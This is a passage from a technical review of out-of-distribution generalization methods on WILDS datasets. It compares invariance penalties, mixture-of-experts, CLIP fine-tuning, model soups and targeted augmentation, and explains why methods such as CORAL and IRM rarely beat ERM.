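| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

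On iWildCam, training on labelled photographs from additional cameras raised macro F1 by almost 12 points, although none of those cameras was in the test set. Without labels, the same photographs did not improve the score of any method tested. On FMoW, the fully labelled model's score rose by nearly 24 points, but it had trained on images from the test years, so it no longer faced the change of period.

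On Amazon, by contrast, the fully labelled model was trained on more than a quarter of a million rated reviews by the people it was tested on, yet its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose by only 2.2 points, or fewer than two reviews out of 75. This supports the suspicion that many reviewers whose ratings are predicted poorly write texts that reveal little about those ratings.

### Requiring invariance only within groups of cameras

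Researchers have also kept developing methods that use only labelled data. Fish, a gradient-matching method from 2021, did not consistently outperform ERM on PovertyMap and Amazon. More recently, researchers have questioned whether a single invariance should hold across every domain.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that adding domains should not help. They score a set of features by how much information it carries about the label, minus a penalty for every pair of domains that the features still distinguish once the label is known. Each added domain brings new pairs, and no penalty is negative, so the best achievable score cannot rise. But a model that drops a shortcut also retains less information about its training labels, and it may do better in a new domain for that reason.

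Their proof that global invariance can discard useful features relies on an example with four domains. In two of them, feature $X_1$ equals the label and $X_2$ is noise, and in the other two the roles are reversed. Neither feature is invariant across all four domains, but each is invariant within the pair where it equals the label.

In this example, however, separate rules for each pair of domains help only if something else in the image, such as the landscape, shows which pair the image resembles. Suppose the label and the noise each equal $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For a given label, the sum $X_1+X_2$ then has the same distribution in all four domains, so it is globally invariant, and it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. No model that sees only these two features can do better, because when they disagree nothing indicates which one to trust.

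The method, MESSI, tries to exploit such clues. A router looks at each image and divides it among six small networks, called experts, whose outputs form a weighted average. For expert $m$, let $\rho_{i,c}$ be the average share of class-$c$ images from domain $i$ that the router assigns to it. MESSI aligns the expert's features for that class between domains $i$ and $j$ with weight

$$a_{ijc}=\sigma(\alpha\rho_{i,c})\,\sigma(\alpha\rho_{j,c}).$$

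MESSI compares each species only with itself, so it avoids CORAL's problem with cameras that record different mixes of species. But its restriction to groups of domains is looser than the idea suggests. If $\sigma$ is the usual logistic function and $\alpha=4$, the value used on iWildCam, two domains that the expert never serves still get a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.96 for two that it serves fully.

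Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of training domains in a rotated version of Colored MNIST while keeping the total number of images fixed. With its lightest penalty, CORAL's accuracy peaked at 72.0% with nine domains and fell to 69.4% with seventeen. With a penalty 500 times as heavy, it fell from a peak of 67.7% to 59.8%. MESSI's accuracy peaked at 75.3% and ended at 73.5%. The steeper fall under heavier penalties supports the claim that alignment hurts accuracy more as the number of domains grows. Without an ERM run, the experiment can't show whether any of these penalties helped.

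### MESSI on iWildCam

On iWildCam, Nguyen and colleagues used the official splits and macro F1 score, and chose models using the OOD validation cameras. They replaced the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S/16, a small transformer, and used lower-resolution images than the official setup. Each batch held eight photographs from each of four cameras. They trained for 150,000 steps, or about 37 passes through the data, compared with 12 passes for the WILDS baselines. They compared MESSI with two other mixture-of-experts models that lack its alignment penalty.

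| Method | ID test | OOD validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMoE | 47.3 | 29.1 | 26.7 |
| OMoE | 47.3 | 29.1 | 28.0 |
| MESSI | 51.1 | 35.5 | 33.2 |

MESSI leads OMoE by 5.2 points at new cameras and by 3.9 at familiar ones. Most of the gain also appears at familiar cameras, which suggests that MESSI is better at classifying species in general, more than that it is more stable across cameras. The published results don't include the variation between runs.

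The comparison also lacks an ERM model with the same transformer. MESSI's score of 33.2 is one point above the augmented ERM score in the WILDS extension, but the two models used different networks, image sizes and training schedules. One of the ERM runs by Irie and colleagues had reached 33.8 in 2021. Nguyen and colleagues say the experiment was meant to compare related models, not to achieve a competitive WILDS score.

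Their DomainBed results do include the missing baseline. On Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset with four locations, ERM with DeiT-S/16 scored 42.0%, GMoE 48.2% and MESSI 49.3%. GMoE, which has experts but no invariance penalty, achieved most of MESSI's improvement over ERM.

A separate test on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, measured the effect of alignment within one architecture, a mixture of experts. The model scored 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% when all domains were aligned, and 87.0% when randomly chosen pairs were aligned. Letting the router choose the pairs raised accuracy to 89.0%, which was no better than using no alignment. Accuracy reached 90.9% only with two further penalties, which make the router send each image to few experts and use all the experts about equally.

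### Reweighting training domains instead

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, train a separate classifier for each training domain instead of searching for one rule that works everywhere. Their method, LADDER, then determines which classifiers to rely on in a new domain. It assumes that domains that look alike also have similar relations between features and labels.

LADDER first learns two sets of features. It trains the style features to identify the domain, and the content features to predict the label while preventing an adversarial classifier from identifying the domain, as in DANN. LADDER therefore still contains an invariance penalty. It then freezes both sets and fits one classifier per domain on the content features.

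At test time LADDER takes unlabelled images from the new domain and measures the distance $d_e$ between their style features and those of each training domain $e$. It keeps the $K$ nearest domains and averages their classifiers' outputs with weights

$$w_e=\frac{e^{-d_e/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=0.5$ and three neighbours at distances 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

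Jiang and colleagues first tested LADDER on simulated data in which the correct rule changes smoothly with style. On a new domain between the training domains, it reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for ERM and 45.9% for IRM. As with Colored MNIST, the designers built in the structure that the method being tested needs.

They then used FMoW, with years as domains, and iWildCam, with cameras as domains. All methods started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and ran with five seeds. The comparison includes EQRM and RDM, two newer methods related to those in WILDS. EQRM minimizes a high quantile of the loss across domains, which is less extreme than minimizing the worst domain's loss, as Group DRO does. RDM matches the distribution of losses across domains. ARM-CML gives the classifier an average of learned features from the unlabelled test images.

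| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 (1.0) | 30.7 (1.9) | 42.3 (5.5) | 11.2 (1.4) |
| IRM | 46.7 (0.5) | 29.1 (1.8) | 34.6 (10.1) | 6.2 (1.1) |
| EQRM | 46.9 (0.6) | 28.9 (1.6) | 40.8 (6.6) | 10.5 (1.4) |
| RDM | 47.2 (1.2) | 29.6 (1.7) | 39.4 (7.7) | 9.0 (1.8) |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 (0.4) | 29.5 (1.5) | 54.1 (1.0) | 14.7 (0.6) |
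| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 (0.3) | 30.5 (1.2) | 44.4 (1.0) | 4.5 (0.3) |
| LADDER | 50.2 (0.3) | 31.5 (0.7) | 61.7 (1.8) | 11.6 (0.7) |
| ERM in WILDS, 2021 | 53.0 (0.6) | 32.3 (1.3) | 71.6 (2.5) | 31.0 (1.3) |

IRM, EQRM and RDM show no clear advantage over ERM in any column. On FMoW, LADDER's average accuracy is 3.5 points higher (more than seven standard errors) than that of the ERM model from the same experiment, but LADDER scores below the 2021 ERM baseline in all four columns.

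On iWildCam, much of the difference from the WILDS results probably comes from the setup. Jiang and colleagues trained on 64 cameras instead of 243 and gave rare classes extra weight in the loss. Similar reweighting had already lowered ERM's score in the original WILDS experiments. Their ERM macro F1 of 11.2 is about a third of the official baseline, and a gain over such a weak model may disappear with the full training data.

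Averaging all the year classifiers equally, without considering style, gives 3.0 of the 3.5 points gained on FMoW (the equal-weights row). Choosing years by their resemblance to the test images adds only half a point. In the worst region, LADDER's lead over ERM is 0.8 points, less than its standard error.

Jiang and colleagues also checked what information the two sets of features contained. A simple classifier identified which of the 11 training years an image came from 63.6% of the time using the style features and 56.2% using the content features, so the adversarial penalty had evidently not hidden the year.

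Style matching helps far more on iWildCam, where it raises accuracy from 44.4% to 61.7%. To do this, LADDER groups the test photographs by camera, so it uses both test images and test-domain labels, neither of which a standard iWildCam model receives. When it treats all the test cameras as one domain, accuracy drops to 41.2%.

On macro F1, the official score, LADDER only matches ERM and is three points behind ARM-CML. Matching a new camera to similar training cameras probably helps the model guess which common animals to expect, but does little for rare ones. A version that sets the weights for each photograph separately, without camera labels at test time, is 3.7 points less accurate than LADDER, but its macro F1 is nearly three points higher, at 14.4. ARM-CML doesn't benefit from the labels either. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the test photographs between cameras, its accuracy stayed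 at 54.1% and its macro F1 rose from 14.7 to 15.1.

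## What raised out-of-distribution scores instead

Much of the improvement on iWildCam and FMoW since 2021 came from starting with a better pretrained network. The WILDS baseline for iWildCam starts from a network trained on ImageNet, while many later entries start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of images and their captions.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and sentences into vectors of the same length. Training moves each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions. CLIP can then classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with one sentence per class, such as "a photo of an impala".

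*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of adapting CLIP. The table shows the average results for ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP network. Both OOD columns show the official WILDS scores.

| Method | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| New classifier on frozen features | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
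| Plain fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
| FLYP, averaged with the original CLIP | 52.5 | 37.1 | – | – |

CLIP does badly on both tasks without further training. Plain fine-tuning, which is ERM starting from CLIP's weights, scores 4.0 points above the 2021 ERM baseline on iWildCam and 6.9 points above it on FMoW. CORAL's lead over ERM on iWildCam in 2021 was only 1.8 points. Goyal and colleagues chose their settings on ID validation data, so the domain labels served only to define the test set.

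Better tuning may explain some of the gain. Irie and colleagues found that minor changes to the training settings improved the ERM baseline's scores by a fairly large margin, mainly on FMoW.

### Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss

Plain fine-tuning drops the text encoder and trains an ordinary classifier on top of the image encoder. FLYP (finetune like you pretrain) instead keeps both encoders and continues with the loss that CLIP used in pretraining. For a batch of $B$ images $I_i$, each paired with a sentence $T_i$ that names its class, the loss is

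$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{f(I_i)\cdot g(T_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(I_i)\cdot g(T_j)}}\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{f(I_i)\cdot g(T_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(I_j)\cdot g(T_i)}},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the encoders' outputs, scaled to length 1. The first sum rewards matching each image to its own sentence, and the second rewards matching each sentence to its own image.

If a batch contains two impalas, the loss pushes the first image away from the second image's sentence, even though that sentence correctly describes both. Removing these clashes lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a two-class set of tumour patches, although it should have helped. Goyal and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning works best when it matches pretraining exactly, but could not explain why.

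On iWildCam, FLYP raised the ID score by 4.1 points over plain fine-tuning but the OOD score by only 0.6, which is less than the margin of error of FLYP's score (1.2 points at 95% confidence). The gap between familiar and new cameras grew from 13.1 to 16.6 points. On FMoW, FLYP had a clearer gain of 2.1 points in the worst region. The ID and OOD columns for FMoW appear to use different measures (average and worst-region accuracy), so the difference between them doesn't measure the drop in performance.

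The model in the last row of the table averages the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original ones. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, offer a possible reason this can help. They split CLIP's image vectors into a large set of interpretable features and checked which ones survived fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, 19% survived, compared with 43% after averaging with the original weights.

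### Model soups

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averages the weights of many fine-tuned models instead of keeping only the best one. All the models start from the same pretrained weights but differ in training settings such as the learning rate and augmentation. The uniform soup is a single network with weights $\frac1k\sum_i\theta_i$, where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ are the weight vectors of the fine-tuned models.

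One bad model can spoil this average, so the main version, the greedy soup, selects its ingredients:

1. Rank the models by accuracy on validation data and start with the best.
2. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if validation accuracy does not fall.
3. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a poor network if they started from different random weights. Models that start from the same pretrained weights tend to end up in the same region of low error, and their average often lies closer to the centre of that region. The averaged model, called a soup, takes no more compute to run than one network, whereas an ensemble runs every model and averages their predictions.

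Wortsman and colleagues plot improvements on both iWildCam and FMoW for ViT-L, a larger CLIP network. According to Goyal and colleagues, the iWildCam soup combined more than 70 models and reached an OOD macro F1 of 43.3, compared with 41.4 for a plainly fine-tuned ViT-L. FLYP reached 46.0, but it used larger input images and averaging with the original CLIP, so its lead over the soup can't be attributed to its loss alone. Replacing the 2021 baseline with a plainly fine-tuned ViT-L added 10.4 points, and the soup added another 1.9. Neither the soup nor FLYP uses domain labels in its training loss.

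*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made more use of the division into domains, by using data from OOD validation domains to choose its training objective. The objective combines nine losses and penalties, none of which compares one domain with another. They include the ordinary classification loss, CLIP's loss and the distance from the pretrained weights. AutoFT decides how much each term should count through many short training runs, scoring each run on up to 1,000 labelled examples from the validation domains. It beat the previous best scores by 6.0 points on iWildCam and 1.5 on FMoW. The iWildCam comparison used the same CLIP network and image size as FLYP's 46.0.

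*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports consistent gains for four CLIP networks, but it describes FMoW as having over 340,000 training images and 17 held-out countries. The WILDS version has 76,863 training images and does not hold out countries, so the paper's FMoW scores may not be comparable with WILDS scores. *WildIng* (2026) reports that camera-trap models built on CLIP often still perform poorly in new places.

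### Randomizing only what should not matter

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) changed the training images instead of the network. Its premise is that some features differ between domains but are still useful in new ones. For example, signs of habitat in a camera's background are useful, but individual trees are not. In Camelyon17, stain colour is useless, but tissue features related to cancer stage, which differs between the hospitals' patients, help to identify tumours.

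A targeted augmentation randomizes the useless features and preserves the useful ones. For iWildCam, it works as follows:

1. Cut the animal out of its photograph, using an outline from a separate segmentation model.
2. Find the training cameras that have also photographed that species.
3. Paste the animal onto a random background from one of those cameras.

The training images then show the same impala against many different backgrounds, but always in places where impalas live. For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues used stain augmentation, which varies the stain color without changing the shapes of the cells.

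They explain the benefit with a linear model in which $p$ features vary between domains and only a few of them affect the label. Let $K$ be the extra error, compared with the best possible model, from ignoring all $p$ features. Complete invariance always costs $K$, however many training domains there are. With $D$ training domains and $D<p$, ordinary training has an extra error of at least

$$K\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big).$$

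With 100 domains and 505 such features, that is about $0.80K$, even with unlimited data from each domain. Under targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D/D$ once $D$ is large enough compared with the number of useful features. The formula for ERM is only a lower bound, so it does not prove that ERM beats complete invariance. In simulations with few examples and few domains, complete invariance did better than ERM.

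On iWildCam, targeted pasting raised OOD macro F1 from 30.2 to 36.5. The best of the other methods, which included CORAL, IRM, DANN and several general-purpose augmentations, reached 33.3. On Camelyon17, varying the stain gave 90.5% accuracy at the test hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative.

Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any training camera, which removes the habitat information. This version still scored 34.7 on iWildCam. Most of the gain came from making the background unreliable, and preserving the habitat added the last 1.8 points, nearly three standard errors. Making a model largely ignore the background can therefore help a good deal when someone specifies exactly which pixels are background.

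The pasting method uses camera labels to decide where each species may appear, while varying the stain needs no hospital labels. Both methods rely on a person who knows what the labels stand for. It is less clear what a developer should randomize in the Amazon reviews or in FMoW, where a new kind of roof may be what identifies a building.

The benefit shrinks with a stronger network. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14, pasting raised the OOD score on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5. On Camelyon17, plain fine-tuning already reached 96.0% at the test hospital, and varying the stain raised this to 97.1%. Plain fine-tuning of a large pretrained network recovered most of the accuracy that the 2021 ERM baseline lost at that hospital, without domain labels or special treatment of colour.

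### Higher accuracy or a smaller gap

A method can raise a model's OOD score by improving its performance everywhere or by reducing how much its performance drops in new domains. Gao and colleagues cite Miller and others, who found that the ID and OOD scores of different models on iWildCam lie close to a straight line. General improvements move a model along this line, while greater robustness lifts it above the line.

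Two ERM scores in the table below, one from 2021 and one for CLIP ViT-L, give a rough estimate of the line. Along it, each extra point at familiar cameras comes with about 1.2 extra points at new ones. A third ERM entry, which uses a different network, is 0.6 points above the line.

| Method on iWildCam | ID | OOD | Gap | Height above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2021 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
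| CORAL, 2021 | 43.5 | 32.8 | 10.7 | 5.9 |
| Pasting onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| Pasting where the species occurs | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| ERM, CLIP ViT-L | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Model soup, CLIP ViT-L | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 | −0.2 |
| FLYP, CLIP ViT-L | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 | −0.2 |

The soup and FLYP lie almost exactly on the line, so their gains look like general improvements in species recognition that also help at new cameras. The two pasting methods lie above the line, which means they made the models more robust.

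CORAL has the smallest gap and the greatest height above the line, but it scores 13 points below FLYP at new cameras. An ecologist who chose by either measure of robustness would get a much worse classifier. Choosing by the gap would also favor the worse of the two versions of pasting, which scores lower at both familiar and new cameras.

The WILDS team did not run a mixed-to-test comparison, which left open whether the test cameras are simply harder. CLIP without fine-tuning provides a rough check because it was not trained on either set of cameras. It scored slightly higher on the new ones (11.0 against 8.7), so the test photographs are not obviously harder, although scores this low are weak evidence.

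### Adapting a foundation model with metadata

Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, use metadata in a different way from CORAL or IRM. Their method, FINO, starts from DINOv3, a large network that Meta trained on images without labels. It continues this training on the new dataset's images, teaching the network to produce consistent features for different views of an image and to fill in hidden patches. A further loss concerns the metadata. For an image $x$ whose metadata field has the value $m$, it is

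$$L_{\text{meta}}(x)=-\log\frac{e^{\phi(x)\cdot p_m/\tau}}{\sum_n e^{\phi(x)\cdot p_n/\tau}},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the image's feature vector, $p_m$ is a running average of the features of images with value $m$, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when the features reveal the value of the field.

The developer decides whether each field is informative or spurious. Training lowers the loss for informative fields and reverses the gradient for spurious ones, so that the network learns to discard information about them, as in DANN. Using prior knowledge and validation data, Gardès and colleagues chose to preserve the geographic subregion and suppress the year for FMoW, and to suppress the time of day for iWildCam. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier on the labelled images.

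The table shows the official OOD scores, with standard deviations in brackets where available. All rows except AutoFT use the same DINOv3 network.

| Method | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| CORAL | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| DANN | 38.5 | 46.2 |
| Group DRO | 26.1 | 46.4 |
| Frozen DINOv3 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| Further training without metadata | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| FINO | 52.9 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.8) |
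| AutoFT, with CLIP | 52.0 (0.4) | 51.8 (0.4) |

On iWildCam, most of FINO's score comes from DINOv3. The frozen network already scores 51.4, and FINO adds 1.5 points. Fine-tuning the network lowers its score by 8 points, which fits the finding by Morelli and colleagues that fine-tuning can erase useful features. When Gardès and colleagues trained the features to predict all four available metadata fields instead of hiding metadata, the score was 52.7, practically the same as FINO's. FINO's small gain is therefore not good evidence for invariance.

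Metadata made a larger difference on FMoW, where FINO scores 4.9 points above the same training without metadata. Encouraging all 13 metadata fields gave no gain, and replacing the metadata with the land-use labels during this stage gave almost none (48.5 at best). The main comparison contains only OOD scores, so it doesn't show whether FINO reduced the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy or improved accuracy in general.

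CORAL, DANN and Group DRO also beat plain fine-tuning on FMoW by more than five points, unlike in 2021. But these three methods, though very different, scored within half a point of each other and only about a point above the frozen network, so they may mainly have limited the damage from fine-tuning. On iWildCam, all three scored well below plain fine-tuning.

### Possible overlap with the test data

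A vast pretraining collection may already include images from the camera traps and places in the test sets. Both datasets were public before WILDS appeared, and OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check it for copies of the test images. Even without copies, the data may include another photographer's pictures of the same national park or species.

CLIP scored poorly before fine-tuning, so it probably had not memorized the test images together with their labels. It may still have been trained on the images without useful captions, which could have improved its features.

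The evidence is ambiguous on whether DINOv3 saw the test cameras during pretraining. Gardès and colleagues repeated their experiments with SigLIP2, a network pretrained on images and text, and its frozen features scored only 11.3 on iWildCam, 40 points below DINOv3's. The gap could come from different pretraining images or from unsuitable settings, since the team reused DINOv3's settings unchanged. The smaller CLIP network scored 31.1 with a new classifier on frozen features, so 11.3 seems low for a model of this kind. FINO still raised SigLIP2's score to 21.4, compared with 16.9 for further training without metadata, so its benefit does not depend on DINOv3 having seen the test cameras.

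## Explanations for the weak results of invariance methods

At least six explanations could account for these results, and more than one may apply to the same dataset. Each implies that the methods will perform worse on some datasets than on others, so comparing datasets helps to test the explanations. RxRx1, the collection of cell images, is a useful sixth case. The laboratory that produced it ran the same experiment in 51 batches, and nearly all of the 1,139 treatments occur in every batch, so the batches differ in how the images look but hardly at all in their labels.

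| Dataset | Training domains | Training examples per domain | Labels across domains | Test domains | CORAL minus ERM | IRM minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 3 | 100,800 | Balanced | The visual outlier | −10.8 | −6.1 |
| RxRx1 | 33 | 1,230 | Nearly identical | Similar mix of cell types | −1.5 | −21.7 |
| iWildCam | 243 | 530 | Very uneven | Random cameras | +1.8 | −15.9 |
| FMoW | 11 | 7,000 | Similar overall | Later years | −0.6 | −2.3 |
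| PovertyMap | 13 or 14 | 740 | Uneven | Other countries | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Amazon | 1,252 | 196 | Probably uneven | Random reviewers | −0.9 | −1.4 |

The last two columns give differences in the official OOD score in 2021.

### Penalties that were too light, or tuning that favoured ERM

Koh and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ERM and then tried only three or four penalty weights for CORAL and IRM. If the weights were too small, both methods amounted to ERM with a different way of sampling domains. The near-ties on FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon are consistent with this. Robey and colleagues found some direct evidence that penalties failed to produce invariance, as IRM's predictions on tissue patches still changed with the staining.

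Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, worked out how a model's use of a feature changes as the penalty grows. They borrowed Landau theory, which physicists use to describe the onset of magnetism. In their simplest model, the network multiplies a feature by $w$ and the classifier multiplies the result by $\theta$. When both are small, the training objective is approximately

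$$-a\,w\theta+\tfrac12(\mu+\lambda\gamma)\,w^2+\tfrac12\mu\,\theta^2 ,$$

where $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ measures how much it varies between domains, and $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. For any given $w$, the best $\theta$ is $aw/\mu$. Substituting this leaves $\tfrac12(\mu+\lambda\gamma-a^2/\mu)\,w^2$. If the bracket is positive, the network does best to set $w=0$ and drop the feature, which happens once

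$$\lambda>\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

In one of their simulations, $\mu$ is 0.2. The shortcut has $a=0.8$ and $\gamma\approx5.3$, while the stable feature has $a=0.6$ and $\gamma\approx0.0005$, which reflects only chance differences between samples of 8,192 examples per domain. By this formula, the shortcut disappears at a penalty weight of about 0.6 and the stable feature at about 3,000. Any weight between these values would remove the shortcut and keep the stable feature, but a search that stops at 0.5 would miss the whole range.

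CORAL's comparison of feature means has a threshold of this kind. Wang and colleagues predict that IRM instead shrinks a shortcut gradually, with possible sharp drops at heavy weights, but does not remove it at any finite weight. Group DRO suppresses a shortcut at first but may leave part of it in place.

In an experiment on handwritten digits with a misleading bright mark in one corner, a CORAL model that had almost stopped responding to the mark used a penalty weight of one million. WILDS tried nothing above 10. The weights are not directly comparable because the networks and tasks differ, but both the experiment and WILDS used CORAL code based on DomainBed, which averages the squared differences over all entries instead of adding them up. If WILDS kept that convention, the penalty was very weak at the weight of 0.1 chosen for Camelyon17, which makes the changed sampling a serious possible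 cause of CORAL's loss of almost 11 points there.

Several results count against this explanation. The penalty cut IRM's score by half on iWildCam and by almost three-quarters on RxRx1, so it clearly had an effect there. Tuning each method separately also gave no clear advantage over ERM, either on DomainBed or in the later WILDS experiments with unlabelled data. Light penalties may therefore explain the near-ties, but better tuning alone seems unlikely to have produced clear wins.

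### Labels spread unevenly across domains

Suppose animals appear in 20% of one camera's photographs and 80% of another's. A perfect animal detector outputs 1 for an animal and 0 for an empty scene. Its means at the two cameras are 0.2 and 0.8, and its variance is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ at both. CORAL's penalty on this feature is

$$(0.8-0.2)^2+(0.16-0.16)^2=0.36 .$$

A feature that outputs the same number for every photograph has a penalty of zero, although it is useless.

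The network can reduce the CORAL penalty without losing any information. If it divides the detector's output by ten, the penalty falls to 0.0036, and the classifier can multiply by ten to keep the predictions the same. Weight decay limits this by penalizing large classifier weights. How much signal CORAL removes in practice therefore depends on the whole training setup, not just on $\lambda$.

If alignment were complete, the features would have exactly the same distribution at both cameras, and the classifier would predict "animal" for the same share $q$ of photographs at each. The true share is 0.2 at the first camera and 0.8 at the second, so the error rates would be at least $|q-0.2|$ and $|0.8-q|$. These add up to at least 0.6, so the average error across the two cameras would be at least 30%, however good the network is.

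IRM accepts the perfect detector but has trouble with an imperfect one. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) distinguishes three properties that researchers have tried to keep constant across domains. The table applies these properties to the two cameras, with a second detector that is right for 90% of animals and 90% of empty scenes.

| What must match at the two cameras | Perfect detector | 90% detector |
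|---|---|---|
| How often the detector fires (CORAL, DANN) | No: 20% and 80% | No: 26% and 74% |
| How often it fires for a given label | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of an animal when it fires (IRM) | Yes: 100% at both | No: 69% and 97% |

The 90% detector works equally well at both cameras, but it violates IRM's condition because its alarms are more likely to be false at the camera where most photographs are empty. Matching the features separately for each label, as MESSI does, avoids this problem. However, this method has nothing to match when two cameras have no species in common.

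This explanation should apply most strongly to iWildCam, where half the cameras have fewer than five classes, and to PovertyMap, where average wealth differs between countries. It should not apply to Camelyon17, where Koh and colleagues made tumour and normal tissue equally common at every hospital. But CORAL led ERM only on iWildCam and trailed it most clearly on Camelyon17, the opposite of the expected pattern.

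RxRx1 is a weaker counterexample to the uneven-label explanation than its balanced batches suggest. With 1,139 treatments, two samples of eight images will almost never share one, so CORAL compares different treatments at nearly every step, even though the full batches contain the same treatments. Uneven labels are still a good reason to expect little from alignment on iWildCam, but they can't be the general cause of the weak results.

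### Too few domains, or too few examples in each

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved how many domains IRM needs in an idealized setting. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same class proportions in every domain. The invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_c$ and a fixed variance. The $d_e$ environmental features also follow a normal distribution, but their mean $y\mu_e$ and variance depend on the domain. The model's input is a mixture of all the features from which it could, in principle, recover each one. It is trained on unlimited data from each of $E$ domains.

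If the mixture is linear and the model learns linear features, the result depends on how $E$ compares with $d_e$:

- With $E>d_e$, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the invariant features.
- With $E\le d_e$, IRM's solution relies on environmental features. There is even a predictor that uses nothing else and has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

A small example shows why the count matters. Suppose two environmental features have variance 1 and, for $y=+1$, means of $(1,\,0.5)$ at hospital A and $(0.5,\,1)$ at hospital B. Each feature's mean differs between hospitals, but their sum has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2 at both. The best weight on a normally distributed feature of this kind is twice its mean divided by its variance, so the sum gets a weight of 1.5 at both hospitals and IRM does not exclude it.

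An added invariant feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1 gives 69% accuracy by itself. Combining it with the sum raises accuracy to 88% at both training hospitals, so IRM selects the combination. The combination's accuracy drops to 38% at a new hospital where the two environmental means are $-1$ and $0.2$. A third training hospital with means $(1,\,-0.5)$ would have exposed the problem, because no weighted sum of the two environmental features would then have the same mean at all three.

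Nobody knows $d_e$ for a real dataset. Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals, but the colours of two dyes alone can vary in six quantities, three per dye. The condition is easier to meet in the datasets with 243 cameras and 1,252 reviewers, yet IRM did not beat ERM on either. The theorem also covers only linear features, whereas deep networks can learn nonlinear ones.

Kamath and colleagues assumed a simpler problem, in which a stable feature, a shortcut and a label are each $+1$ or $-1$, and every domain's distribution is known exactly. The exact form of IRM can then recover the stable rule from two domains. This fits the condition above, since there is one shortcut. The simplified form behind IRMv1 may fail, and adding domains does not help.

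Let the model output $u$ when both features are $+1$, and $v$ when the stable feature is $+1$ and the shortcut is $-1$, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. With squared error, IRMv1's penalty is zero in a domain when the average of $f^2$ equals the average of $f\cdot y$. If the stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, $u=v=0.8$ satisfies this condition however often the shortcut agrees with the label. So does $u\approx0.96$, $v\approx0.29$, but this model is much less confident when the shortcut disagrees with the stable feature.

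The second model meets the condition however often the shortcut agrees with the label, so neither adding domains nor changing the penalty weight can rule it out. If the shortcut agrees 90% and 80% of the time in two training domains, the second model has an average loss of 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the stable one, and IRMv1 selects it. Its loss rises to 0.76 in a domain where the shortcut agrees only 10% of the time. Such extra solutions exist only when the stable feature agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time. IRM succeeded in the earlier worked example because the stable feature agreed only 75% of the time.

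Both analyses assume unlimited data. In finite samples, a stable feature's agreement with the label varies by chance. If the feature agrees with the label in 75% of one sample and 74% of another, its best weight differs between them, and an exact constraint would rule the feature out. A penalty tolerates small differences, but in a sample of eight photographs the measured agreement is typically off by about 15 percentage points.

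Simulations by Wang and colleagues show how small samples narrow the range of useful penalty weights. With 256 examples per domain instead of 8,192, chance differences between domains raise the stable feature's $\gamma$ from about 0.0005 to 0.03. By their formula, the penalty then removes the stable feature at a weight of about 56 instead of 3,000, while the weight needed to remove the shortcut hardly changes. In the experiments, the penalty did damage stable features at lower weights when the samples were smaller.

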